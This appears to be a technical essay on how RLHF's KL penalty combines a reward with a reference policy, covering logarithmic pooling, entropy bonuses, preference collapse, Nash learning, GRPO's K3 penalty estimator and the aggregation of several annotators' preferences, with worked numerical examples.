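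For the drinks, we can subtract 2 from every reward without changing the optimum. The rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and their exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If we draw suggestions from the reference policy and keep coffee 14% of the time, tea 37% of the time and cocoa always, we keep about 27% of the draws, and these follow the optimal policy for a beta of one. Halving beta squares the probability of keeping each drink, as if every suggestion had to pass the same test twice. Lowering beta therefore acts like repeating the evidence, and raising it weakens the evidence, which is why *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong.

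Since J(π) equals a constant minus β times KL(π‖π\*), maximising it means looking for the policy closest to the posterior. Statisticians call this *variational inference*. Korbak and colleagues stress that it separates defining the distribution we want from finding a model that approximates it. A poor policy may therefore be due to a bad target or a bad approximation, and these have different remedies. One can also define the target without a numerical reward. For example, to stop a dialogue system from cursing, one can multiply the reference policy by zero for responses that contain a curse word and by one for the rest, which leaves the relative probabilities of the other responses unchanged.

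They also use the Bayesian view to explain why the penalty is there. Maximising reward alone makes the model collapse onto its highest-scoring responses, which they argue would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that for tasks such as translation one might care only about the single best output, but point out that even then a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality.

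"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for RLHF. It notes that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to collapse, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises KL(target‖policy) and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to RLHF. The paper concludes that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success. The comparison supports using a target distribution, but it does not show that RLHF's target is the right one.

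The algebra is correct, but whether the reward is evidence depends on what it measures. For an offensiveness classifier, the interpretation is nearly literal, because a text either is or isn't offensive by some standard and the classifier estimates the probability that it is. With a Bradley-Terry reward, the 0.37 for tea is the odds that an annotator would choose tea over cocoa, not the probability that tea is correct or acceptable, so calling it a likelihood is a choice of description. Korbak and colleagues themselves write that disagreement among annotators makes it problematic to speak of a ground truth for the reward model.

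They also acknowledge that their account does not explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as average reward rising roughly linearly with the square root of KL(policy‖reference) during training. The formula for the optimum partly explains this. If rewards under the reference policy follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², the optimal policy gains σ²/β in average reward at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. But this compares the optimal policies for different values of β, and a model may not pass through them during training.

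### Reward scale and beta

The optimal policy depends on the reward and beta only through the ratio r(x)/β, so doubling all the rewards and beta leaves the policy unchanged. Whether a beta of 0.1 is large or small therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

The weight of 1/β is partly a matter of convention, because we could instead absorb β into the reward and construct the Luce distribution from r(x)/β. The policy would be the same, but it would be a plain product with a weight of one on each source. With β = 0.5, the total weight is three under the first description and two under the second.

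The Bradley-Terry model can determine the scale of the rewards if it describes the annotators accurately. Rewards of 1 and 2 for tea and cocoa then mean that annotators pick cocoa 73% of the time. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models often overfit the comparisons they learn from, and they suggest that r(x)/β may be closer to the true reward than r(x) is. In that case, β both corrects the reward model's confidence and sets how far the policy may move from the reference. A developer who finds that a β of 0.1 works well can't tell from that alone whether it works because it corrects the confidence or because it sets a suitable limit on the policy.

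None of the axioms discussed so far determines the right ratio. External Bayesianity, for example, holds for every beta if the reward is a fixed factor. The Bayesian interpretation does not determine the ratio either, and Korbak and colleagues list its lack of much guidance on choosing such settings among its limitations. A model's developers have to decide how much it should follow the annotators and how much it should follow its earlier training. They can test different betas, but they first need a standard for judging the results.

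### Adding an entropy bonus

The other way to restore external Bayesianity keeps the reward as a source and changes the objective. Take the usual objective and add the policy's entropy, H(π), with a coefficient of one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] + H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward equals the log of the Luce distribution plus a constant, and the constant does not affect which policy is best. The average log probability under the Luce distribution plus the entropy of π is −KL(π‖P_Luce). Maximising the new objective is therefore the same as minimising

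$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P_{\text{Luce}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Dividing by 1 + β turns this into J₁, the weighted average divergence that the logarithmic pool minimises. The solution is a true logarithmic pool:

$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{Luce}}(x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

The weights now sum to one for every β, so the pool counts shared evidence once and preserves any distribution on which the two sources agree. Standard RLHF lacks the entropy bonus, so it penalises variety compared with the logarithmic pool. The relative weights are the same, but the standard optimum is the logarithmic pool raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

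| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luce distribution | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Beta = 1, standard | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Beta = 1, entropy bonus | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Beta = 0.5, standard | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Beta = 0.5, entropy bonus | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Beta = 0.1, standard | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | > 0.99 |
| Beta = 0.1, entropy bonus | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The difference is small when beta is one because the effects of the two sources happen to nearly cancel. As beta shrinks, standard RLHF moves towards suggesting only cocoa, while the version with the entropy bonus moves towards the Luce distribution.

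Others have separated the entropy from the rest of the penalty for practical reasons. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the standard KL penalty into a *cross-entropy* term, which favours responses that are probable under the reference, and an entropy term, which favours variety. Its method, Soft Preference Learning, lets developers set the two separately. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the optimum when the coefficients are γ for the cross-entropy term and ζ for the entropy term:

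$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\gamma/\zeta}\; e^{r(x)/\zeta}$$

Standard RLHF has γ = ζ = β. When ζ is larger than γ, the formula gives extra weight to responses that were improbable under the reference. In the coding paper, this is meant to preserve a variety of correct solutions. The exponents on the reference and the Luce distribution sum to (1 + γ)/ζ, so the result is a logarithmic pool only if ζ = 1 + γ. Setting γ to β and ζ to 1 + β gives the version above. Most other settings encourage variety without restoring external Bayesianity.

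Here the reward scale and beta no longer matter only through their ratio, because the entropy coefficient stays at one. The weights still sum to one for any beta, so the axiom again does not determine the balance between reward and reference.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues start from a different complaint about the same formula. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and 30% prefer oranges, and the reward model captures this exactly. They want a model that, when it has to choose between the two, picks apples 70% of the time. They call this *preference matching*, and it means that the policy should equal the Luce distribution. Standard RLHF instead multiplies the odds from the reward by the odds from the reference policy:

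$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

The table applies this to the 70% preference for apples.

| Reference policy's probability for apples | Beta | RLHF optimum for apples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 79% | 1 | 90% |
| 99% | 1 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |

The policy matches people's preferences only in the first row, where beta is one and the reference policy is neutral. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores one side. In the fourth row, the reference policy overrides the majority. In the last row, the reference policy is neutral, and the small beta alone turns odds of 2.3 to one into about 4,800 to one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves that standard RLHF can amplify majority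 preferences by several orders of magnitude when subpopulations disagree. These mismatches would occur even if the reward model had no errors, so collecting better comparisons would not remove them.

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompts with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policies usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that response length may be one cause. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that make it up, so it tends to fall exponentially as the response gets longer. If length is a cause, much of the reference policy's "preference" in the formula is a bias towards short responses. This is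 another reason to be careful about reading the optimum as a compromise between two opinions.

Their correction removes the reference policy from the penalty, so the objective becomes the average reward plus the entropy. By the same steps as for the entropy bonus, this objective equals a constant minus KL(π‖P_Luce), so the optimum is the Luce distribution. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, no other penalty based only on the policy's own probabilities gives this result for every reward.

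On its own, this correction worked badly. OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text with a *perplexity* of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15, compared with 5.48. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, and lower values usually indicate more natural text. Almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model was trained to compare sensible responses, so it may not give nonsense a low enough reward. A reference policy would give most of these strings very low probability.

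The logarithmic pool from the previous section would probably run into the same difficulty. With a beta of 0.1, the reference policy's weight is only 1/11. If a fluent response is a million times as probable under that policy as a particular piece of nonsense, the pool reduces the ratio to about 3.5, and there are vastly more nonsensical strings than fluent ones. Standard RLHF always keeps a weight of one on the reference policy. The excess weight that breaks external Bayesianity therefore lets the reward have a strong influence without weakening the reference policy's protection against nonsense.

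Xiao and colleagues address this with a *conditional* version, which uses the entropy bonus for responses whose probability under the reference is above a threshold and the standard penalty for the rest. They measured its success by the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's choices within pairs of responses, which is zero for a perfect match. The table gives the result for the best of three thresholds in each case.

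| | Beta | Standard RLHF | Conditional version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41% come from the third and fourth rows. The conditional version reduced the divergence in every row, as it was designed to do, but it remained far from a perfect match. It also made the responses longer and less varied. For Llama-2-7B with a beta of one, the average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is built around an entropy bonus. Both models are small by current standards, and the paper says that tests on much larger ones would have been desirable.

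Matching people's preferences is also not always the right aim. Xiao and colleagues want it only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. If 30% of annotators prefer a response with a false date, a model that matches their preferences gives the false date 30% of the time, which is worse than always giving the correct one.

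## Training algorithms that combine reward and reference differently

The RLHF optimum is a normalized product of the reference policy and the exponentiated reward because the reward is a fixed number for each response and the penalty is KL(policy‖reference). Nash learning from human feedback changes how the reward enters, so its solution is still a product, but the exponent depends on the policy itself. GRPO changes both the reward term and the penalty, and the policy it settles on isn't a product of this kind.

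### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which estimates P(x ≻ y), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response x to response y. Two players each choose a policy to maximise the probability that their response is preferred, minus beta times the standard KL penalty. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a *quantal response equilibrium*, an older idea from game theory in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one.

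Vojnovic and Yun give the equation that the equilibrium policy satisfies:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[P(x \succ y)\big]\right)$$

If we hold the opponent's policy fixed, a response's average win rate against it is an ordinary reward, so the standard RLHF solution applies. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy π, so π appears on both sides of the solution's equation.

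The difference from RLHF matters most when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three equally large groups in which two thirds prefer response B to A, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer C to B. A reward model trained on equally many comparisons of each pair would give all three responses the same reward, so RLHF would leave the reference policy unchanged. If the reference gives A 80% and B and C 10% each, solving the equation with a beta of 0.1 gives A 63%, B 30% and C 7%. B's probability rises because B is usually preferred to A, the policy's most common response, and C's falls because A is usually preferred to C.

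Vojnovic and Yun interpret this as logarithmic pooling with weights that depend on the policy. The exponential is a product with one factor, exp(P(x ≻ y)), for each opposing response y, raised to the power π(y)/β. These exponents and the reference's weight of one sum to 1 + 1/β, so the result is again a multiplicative combination in the terms used here. Treating the reward as a fixed factor no longer restores external Bayesianity in general, because updating the reference changes the policy and therefore the exponents.

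Nash-MD, the training method of Munos and colleagues, starts each step by forming a true logarithmic pool of the current policy and the reference, with weights that sum to one. It then shifts probability towards responses preferred to the pool's. Munos and colleagues tested several weights on text summarisation, with a language model as the judge. The version with a weight of 0.125 on the reference beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons, while a version that trained only against the reference beat it in 15%. They caution that the experiment was not meant to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, since the two rely on different learned models.

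### The group advantage in GRPO

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses and compares each one with the rest of the group. A response's *advantage* is the amount by which its reward rᵢ exceeds the group's average reward m, measured in units of s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Suppose GRPO samples a group of four responses, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one response is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If three are correct, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change these advantages. GRPO therefore discards the scale of the rewards, which in RLHF determines how far the policy moves from the reference for a given beta.

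Let A_π(x) be the average advantage of a response x when the rest of its group comes from the policy π. In groups of two, the response with the higher reward gets 1 and the other gets −1, so A_π(x) is the probability that x beats a random response from the policy minus the probability that it loses. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the win rate from Nash learning. In very large groups, A_π(x) is x's reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. That standard deviation shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, which reduces the penalty's relative weight.

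### Why the penalty behaves like the swapped one

GRPO estimates the KL divergence from the responses it samples. Let ρ be the ratio π_ref(x)/π(x). The estimator, known as K3 and due to John Schulman, is

$$K_3(x) = \rho - \log\rho - 1$$

K3 is never negative. It is also an unbiased estimate of the size of the standard penalty, KL(policy‖reference), because ρ averages one over responses sampled from π.

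Training follows the gradient of the penalty, though, and the gradient of K3 is different. When the policy changes, so does the value of K3 for each response, and so does how often each response comes up. GRPO draws its responses from a fixed copy of the policy, so its gradient captures only the first effect. Vojnovic and Yun work out the derivative with respect to π(x) at a *stationary* policy, meaning one that the next round of training would leave unchanged:

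| | Derivative with respect to π(x) |
| --- | --- |
| Average K3, as GRPO computes it | −ρ + 1 |
| Swapped KL penalty | −ρ |
| Standard KL penalty | −log ρ + 1 |

The added constant has no effect because the probabilities must sum to one. GRPO's penalty therefore leads to the same stationary policies as KL(reference‖policy).

When a response is 100 times as probable under the reference as under the policy, ρ is 100 and log ρ is only 4.6, so GRPO pushes the response's probability back up much harder than the standard penalty does. When a response is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, ρ is 0.01 and log ρ is −4.6. The standard penalty then pushes the probability down strongly, and more strongly as ρ falls, while GRPO's downward push never exceeds beta.

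Vojnovic and Yun write that it is unclear whether DeepSeek intended this. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, reach the same conclusion about the gradient and call such implementations a bug. They point out that the regularising effect is incidental because it comes from the term ρ − 1, which is included only to reduce noise. In their simulations with 100 possible responses, training with K3 converged to the optimum for the swapped penalty instead of the intended one.

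### The rule that results

We can now find the stationary policy. At a maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not help, so the marginal value of probability has to equal the same number λ for every response the policy gives:

$$A_\pi(x) + \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi(x)} = \lambda$$

Multiplying by π(x) and summing over the responses shows that λ is the average advantage plus β. The average advantage is zero, because the advantages in every group sum to zero, so λ = β. Rearranging gives

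$$\pi(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot\frac{1}{1-u(x)}, \qquad u(x) = \frac{A_\pi(x)}{\beta}$$

The standard penalty would instead multiply the reference by exp(u) and rescale. The factors 1/(1 − u) and exp(u) are close when u is near zero. As u approaches one, 1/(1 − u) goes to infinity, while exp(u) only approaches about 2.72. As u becomes very negative, 1/(1 − u) falls toward zero much more slowly than exp(u).

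The same shape arises with an ordinary reward and no groups. Tang and Munos, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) all give the optimum under the swapped penalty as

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\lambda - r(x)}$$

Here λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Swapping the penalty is therefore enough to change the rule. The next table applies the formula to the earlier drink example, where the reference gives coffee, tea and cocoa probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

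| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta = 1, standard penalty | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Beta = 1, swapped penalty | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Beta = 0.5, standard penalty | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Beta = 0.5, swapped penalty | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Beta = 0.1, standard penalty | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | > 0.99 |
| Beta = 0.1, swapped penalty | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

With a beta of one, the swapped penalty moves more probability to cocoa, the rare response with the highest reward, than the standard penalty does. With a beta of 0.1, it keeps coffee at 3%, whereas the standard penalty reduces it to about one in 70 million.

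Because λ depends on every response, the odds between coffee and tea depend on cocoa's reward, which cannot happen under the multiplicative rule. External Bayesianity also fails, even if the reward stays fixed. Suppose we update on the remark about a long night of work, which favours coffee by four to one. With a beta of one, the probability of coffee is 65% if we combine first and then update, but 44% if we update the reference policy first and then combine.

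### Two possible answers

With two answers, the equation has a closed-form solution. Let p be the policy's probability for the better answer, p_ref the reference's, and γ the *margin*, the probability that the better answer wins a comparison minus the probability that it loses. In groups of two, the better answer faces the other one with probability 1 − p, so its expected advantage is γ(1 − p). Substituting this into the rule gives a quadratic equation, and Vojnovic and Yun's solution is

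$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,p_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

In the limit of large groups, the solution is

$$p = \frac{2\beta^2 p_{\text{ref}}+1+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2 p_{\text{ref}}(1-p_{\text{ref}})}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

The large-group formula contains neither a margin nor a reward, so a tiny difference in expected reward has the same effect as a huge one.

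If GRPO used the standard penalty with groups of two, it would multiply the reference's odds by exp(γ/β). The table compares the three rules for a margin of 1 and a β of 0.5.

| Reference's probability for the better answer | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, large groups | Standard penalty, groups of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
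| One in a million | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.000007 |

In the 1% row, the standard penalty multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by e², or about 7.4. GRPO with groups of two multiplies the probability itself by 51, because u is 0.98, which makes 1/(1 − u) large.

Vojnovic and Yun prove that p is always at least 1 − β/γ in groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) in large groups, provided that the reference gives the better answer some probability. If the reference gives that answer zero probability, p stays at zero. At these settings, a low but nonzero reference probability therefore does little to limit the probability of a highly rewarded answer. This is useful when the reference gives a correct proof too little probability, but dangerous when the reward is wrong, for example if a reward model gives a high score to a false answer that has a very low reference probability. The standard penalty would hold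 that answer's probability at 7%, while GRPO would raise it to at least 50%.

Sometimes, however, the swapped penalty gives the reference more weight than the standard penalty does. In the 50% row, the standard penalty shifts more probability to the better answer than GRPO with groups of two does. At small betas, the reward largely determines the outcome under both penalties. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default beta of 0.04 in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and suggest that the result may mostly reflect the reward. At that setting, GRPO with groups of two gives the better answer a probability of at least 96%. The standard penalty would also leave the reference little influence, because it would multiply the better answer's odds by about 72 billion. That answer would stay unlikely only if the reference made it extremely improbable, as is often the case for long responses.

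### Restoring the multiplicative form

Vojnovic and Yun show that a small change to GRPO restores the intended penalty. It multiplies each K3 term by the *importance ratio*, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the fixed copy that generated it. This accounts for how often each response would come up as the policy changes, and the stationary policy becomes

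$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{A_\pi(x)/\beta}$$

The exponent still depends on the policy, as in Nash learning. Recovering the RLHF form also requires not dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. The expected advantage is then (1 − 1/G) times the difference between x's reward and the policy's average reward, where G is the group size. Training with groups of two therefore acts like RLHF with twice the beta, and the effective beta approaches its original value as groups grow.

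Correcting the penalty while keeping the standard deviation can produce more than one stationary policy. Vojnovic and Yun show that with two possible answers and large groups, a small beta leads to complete certainty in the better answer, while a sufficiently large beta allows two stationary policies. If the reference gives the better answer a probability of 1% and beta is 0.5, solving their condition gives stationary probabilities of 38% and 91%. A policy that starts at 1% would rise to 38% and stay there, but one that got slightly above 91% would continue to certainty, because the shrinking standard deviation inflates the advantage faster than the penalty grows. The final policy can therefore depend on where training starts, which isn't true of a pooling rule or of the equilibrium in Nash learning.

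### Limits of the analysis

All these results describe policies that further training would leave unchanged, but real training may not reach them. In the last row of the table, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 responses would contain the better answer at the start, so training might never sample it. Vojnovic and Yun also ignore *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy, and justify this for small steps. They let the policy be any distribution, whereas a neural network cannot adjust the probability of one response without affecting others.

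Treating each response as a single choice is also a simplification, because language models generate one token at a time and GRPO computes its penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that this token-by-token penalty leaves out each token's effect on later ones. With K3, the resulting gradient does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, because the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas a true swapped penalty would take it from the reference. The swapped penalty therefore describes GRPO exactly when a response is a single choice, and approximately otherwise.

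The practical effect also depends on how far the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, and the K3 gradient and the correct one gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two penalties are nearly equal. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it, the correct gradient steadily reduced KL(policy‖reference), but K3 made little progress.

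### KL estimators in current practice

Which penalty a system implements depends on the estimator and on where the code puts it. K1 is the plain log ratio, log(π/π_ref), and K2 is half its square. *SeRL* (2025) reports that two other reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and Reinforce++, subtract K1 from the reward, while GRPO puts K3 in the loss, the quantity that training software differentiates directly. Tang and Munos's analysis gives the expected gradient in each case, again treating a response as one choice:

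| Implementation | Penalty that training follows |
| --- | --- |
| K1 subtracted from the reward | Standard |
| K1 in the loss | None, because its gradient averages zero |
| K2 in the loss | Standard |
| K3 in the loss | Swapped |
| K3 times the importance ratio, in the loss | Standard |

K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the correct gradient, so an estimator's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its effect in training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 because its gradient is correct. In the paper's tests on language models that generate text by gradually removing noise, K3 caused severe instability and sudden jumps in the gradient, while training with K2 remained stable.

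DeepSeek has since modified GRPO. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) report multiplies K3 by the importance ratio and says that the uncorrected gradient gives unbounded weight to tokens that are much less probable under the policy than under the reference. This weight is the −ρ term in Vojnovic and Yun's derivative. DeepSeek also no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun say these two changes together bring GRPO back to the RLHF form. The 1/(1 − u) rule therefore describes the original GRPO better than it describes DeepSeek's later models.

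The correction is still partial, because DeepSeek applies the importance ratio to individual tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that this gives an unbiased gradient for the token-level penalty, while unbiased corrections for whole sequences have high variance. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the variance of the whole-sequence ratio grows exponentially with response length, which is why practical algorithms accept some bias and use token-level ratios.

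Some training uses no KL penalty. DeepSeek reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in domains such as mathematics. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, includes a K3 penalty in its written objective but sets its coefficient to zero. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when answers are simply right or wrong, a KL penalty on the whole policy, in either direction, keeps the optimal policy's chance of a correct answer below one. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a beta of 0.5 and a reference that is right 1% of the time, that chance is 7% under the standard penalty and 51% when the two distributions in the penalty are swapped.

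Without a penalty, the objective doesn't include the reference policy, so there is no reference to pool with the reward. If several answers are equally correct, any split of probability among them is optimal, and the split the model learns depends on its starting point and the course of training.

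## Pooling the preferences of several people

So far, a single reward function has represented everyone whose preferences count. If people disagree, a developer could use a separate reward function for each person and train on the average. This combines their preferences in a true logarithmic pool, unlike the way standard RLHF combines the reward with the reference policy.

### Averaging rewards

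Let person i have a reward rᵢ, a weight wᵢ and a Luce distribution pᵢ with normalising constant Zᵢ. Raising each Luce distribution to its weight and multiplying gives

$$\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i} = \prod_i\left(\frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{Z_i}\right)^{w_i} = \frac{e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x)}}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling removes it and leaves the Luce distribution of the average reward. This is the result from Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier.

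It also holds after fine-tuning. Suppose each person gets a separate policy πᵢ, the RLHF optimum for that person's reward, and all the policies share a reference and a beta. Then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r_i(x)/\beta}\right)^{w_i} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x)/\beta}$$

After rescaling, the right-hand side is the RLHF optimum for the average reward. A developer therefore gets the same policy by averaging the rewards and training once as by training a policy for each person and pooling the policies. The weights must sum to one, because otherwise the exponent on the reference policy would change.

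Suppose a second person in the drink example has the opposite tastes, with rewards of 2 for coffee, 1 for tea and 0 for cocoa. Beta is 1 and the weights are equal.

| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Policy for person 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Policy for person 2 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic pool of the two policies | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

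The average reward is 1 for every drink, so the disagreement cancels and the pool equals the reference policy. If person 2's policy had a beta of 0.5, person 2's rewards would count double. If the two policies started from different references, the result would contain a logarithmic pool of those references.

### Larger rewards carry more weight

Even with equal weights, a person whose rewards are larger in scale has more influence on the pool. The two sources with opposite tastes in condolence letters had an equal-weight pool of 0.18, 0.63 and 0.18. Doubling source 1's rewards changes the pool to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, so letter C, source 2's favourite, loses most of its probability.

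Someone who picks response a over b 99% of the time has log-odds of 4.60 in favour of a, while someone who picks b 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41 in favour of b. In a logarithmic pool with equal weights, eleven people like the second would not quite cancel out one like the first.

Large rewards indicate consistent choices, which may come from strong feeling or careful reading. An annotator who has strong feelings but answers carelessly would have small rewards and little influence. A developer could rescale everyone's rewards to the same range, but comparisons alone do not show whether two people with the same range care equally.

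### Fitting one reward model to everyone's labels

Developers usually put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit a single reward model instead of a separate one for each person. The model's input doesn't include who made each choice. If all annotators label a pair equally often, the share of labels that favour response *a* approaches the average of their choice probabilities as the number of labels grows. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on models that evaluate responses, defines the population's preference as this average.

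Mixing labels is thus a linear pool of the choice probabilities for each pair, while averaging rewards is a logarithmic pool. The table compares the two methods for annotators with equal weights.

| Annotators' probabilities of preferring a to b | Mixed labels | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 and 0.40 | 0.695 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 and 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

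In the last row, mixing labels ranks b higher, as two of the three annotators do, while averaging rewards ranks a higher because the third annotator is so consistent. The first two rows differ only in whether an annotator picks b once in a hundred comparisons or once in a thousand. This difference barely affects the mixed labels but moves the logarithmic pool by seven percentage points, and estimating a rate that low would take thousands of labels from one person.

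*Judging with Confidence* also considers annotators who always give the same answer to the same comparison, so their probabilities are zero or one. The average probability for a response is then the fraction of people who prefer it. The logarithmic pool is undefined if two such annotators disagree, because each vetoes the other's choice by giving it probability zero.

Mixed labels also create a problem for the reward model. The Bradley-Terry model requires the odds of a against c to equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that comparison data fit a single Bradley-Terry model exactly when we can give each response a positive number so that the ratio of any two numbers equals the observed odds between those responses. A mixture of people can violate this even if each person satisfies it.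 Suppose one annotator prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.99 each, and therefore a to c with probability 0.9999, while another is indifferent between all three. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.745 for a over b, 0.745 for b over c and 0.75 for a over c, but a Bradley-Terry model with the first two values would require about 0.90 for a over c.

Averaging log-odds never causes this problem, because the average of several people's reward differences is the difference between their average rewards. Fitting one reward model to mixed labels, however, gives only the best approximation to data that the model cannot reproduce exactly.

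### The link to Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted in the standard way to several people's preferences ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any reward to any response.

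We can see why by setting the derivative of the training loss to zero. Let p(a,b) be the share of labels that favour a over b, r̂ the fitted reward and σ the logistic function. For each response a, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)$$

The left-hand side is proportional to a's Borda count. The right-hand side rises with a's fitted reward, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty to keep the rewards finite, but it does not change the order.

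Borda count can rank responses differently from average reward. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward from the information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average reward by 1.2, but Borda count favours leaving it out because only one user in five prefers to see it.

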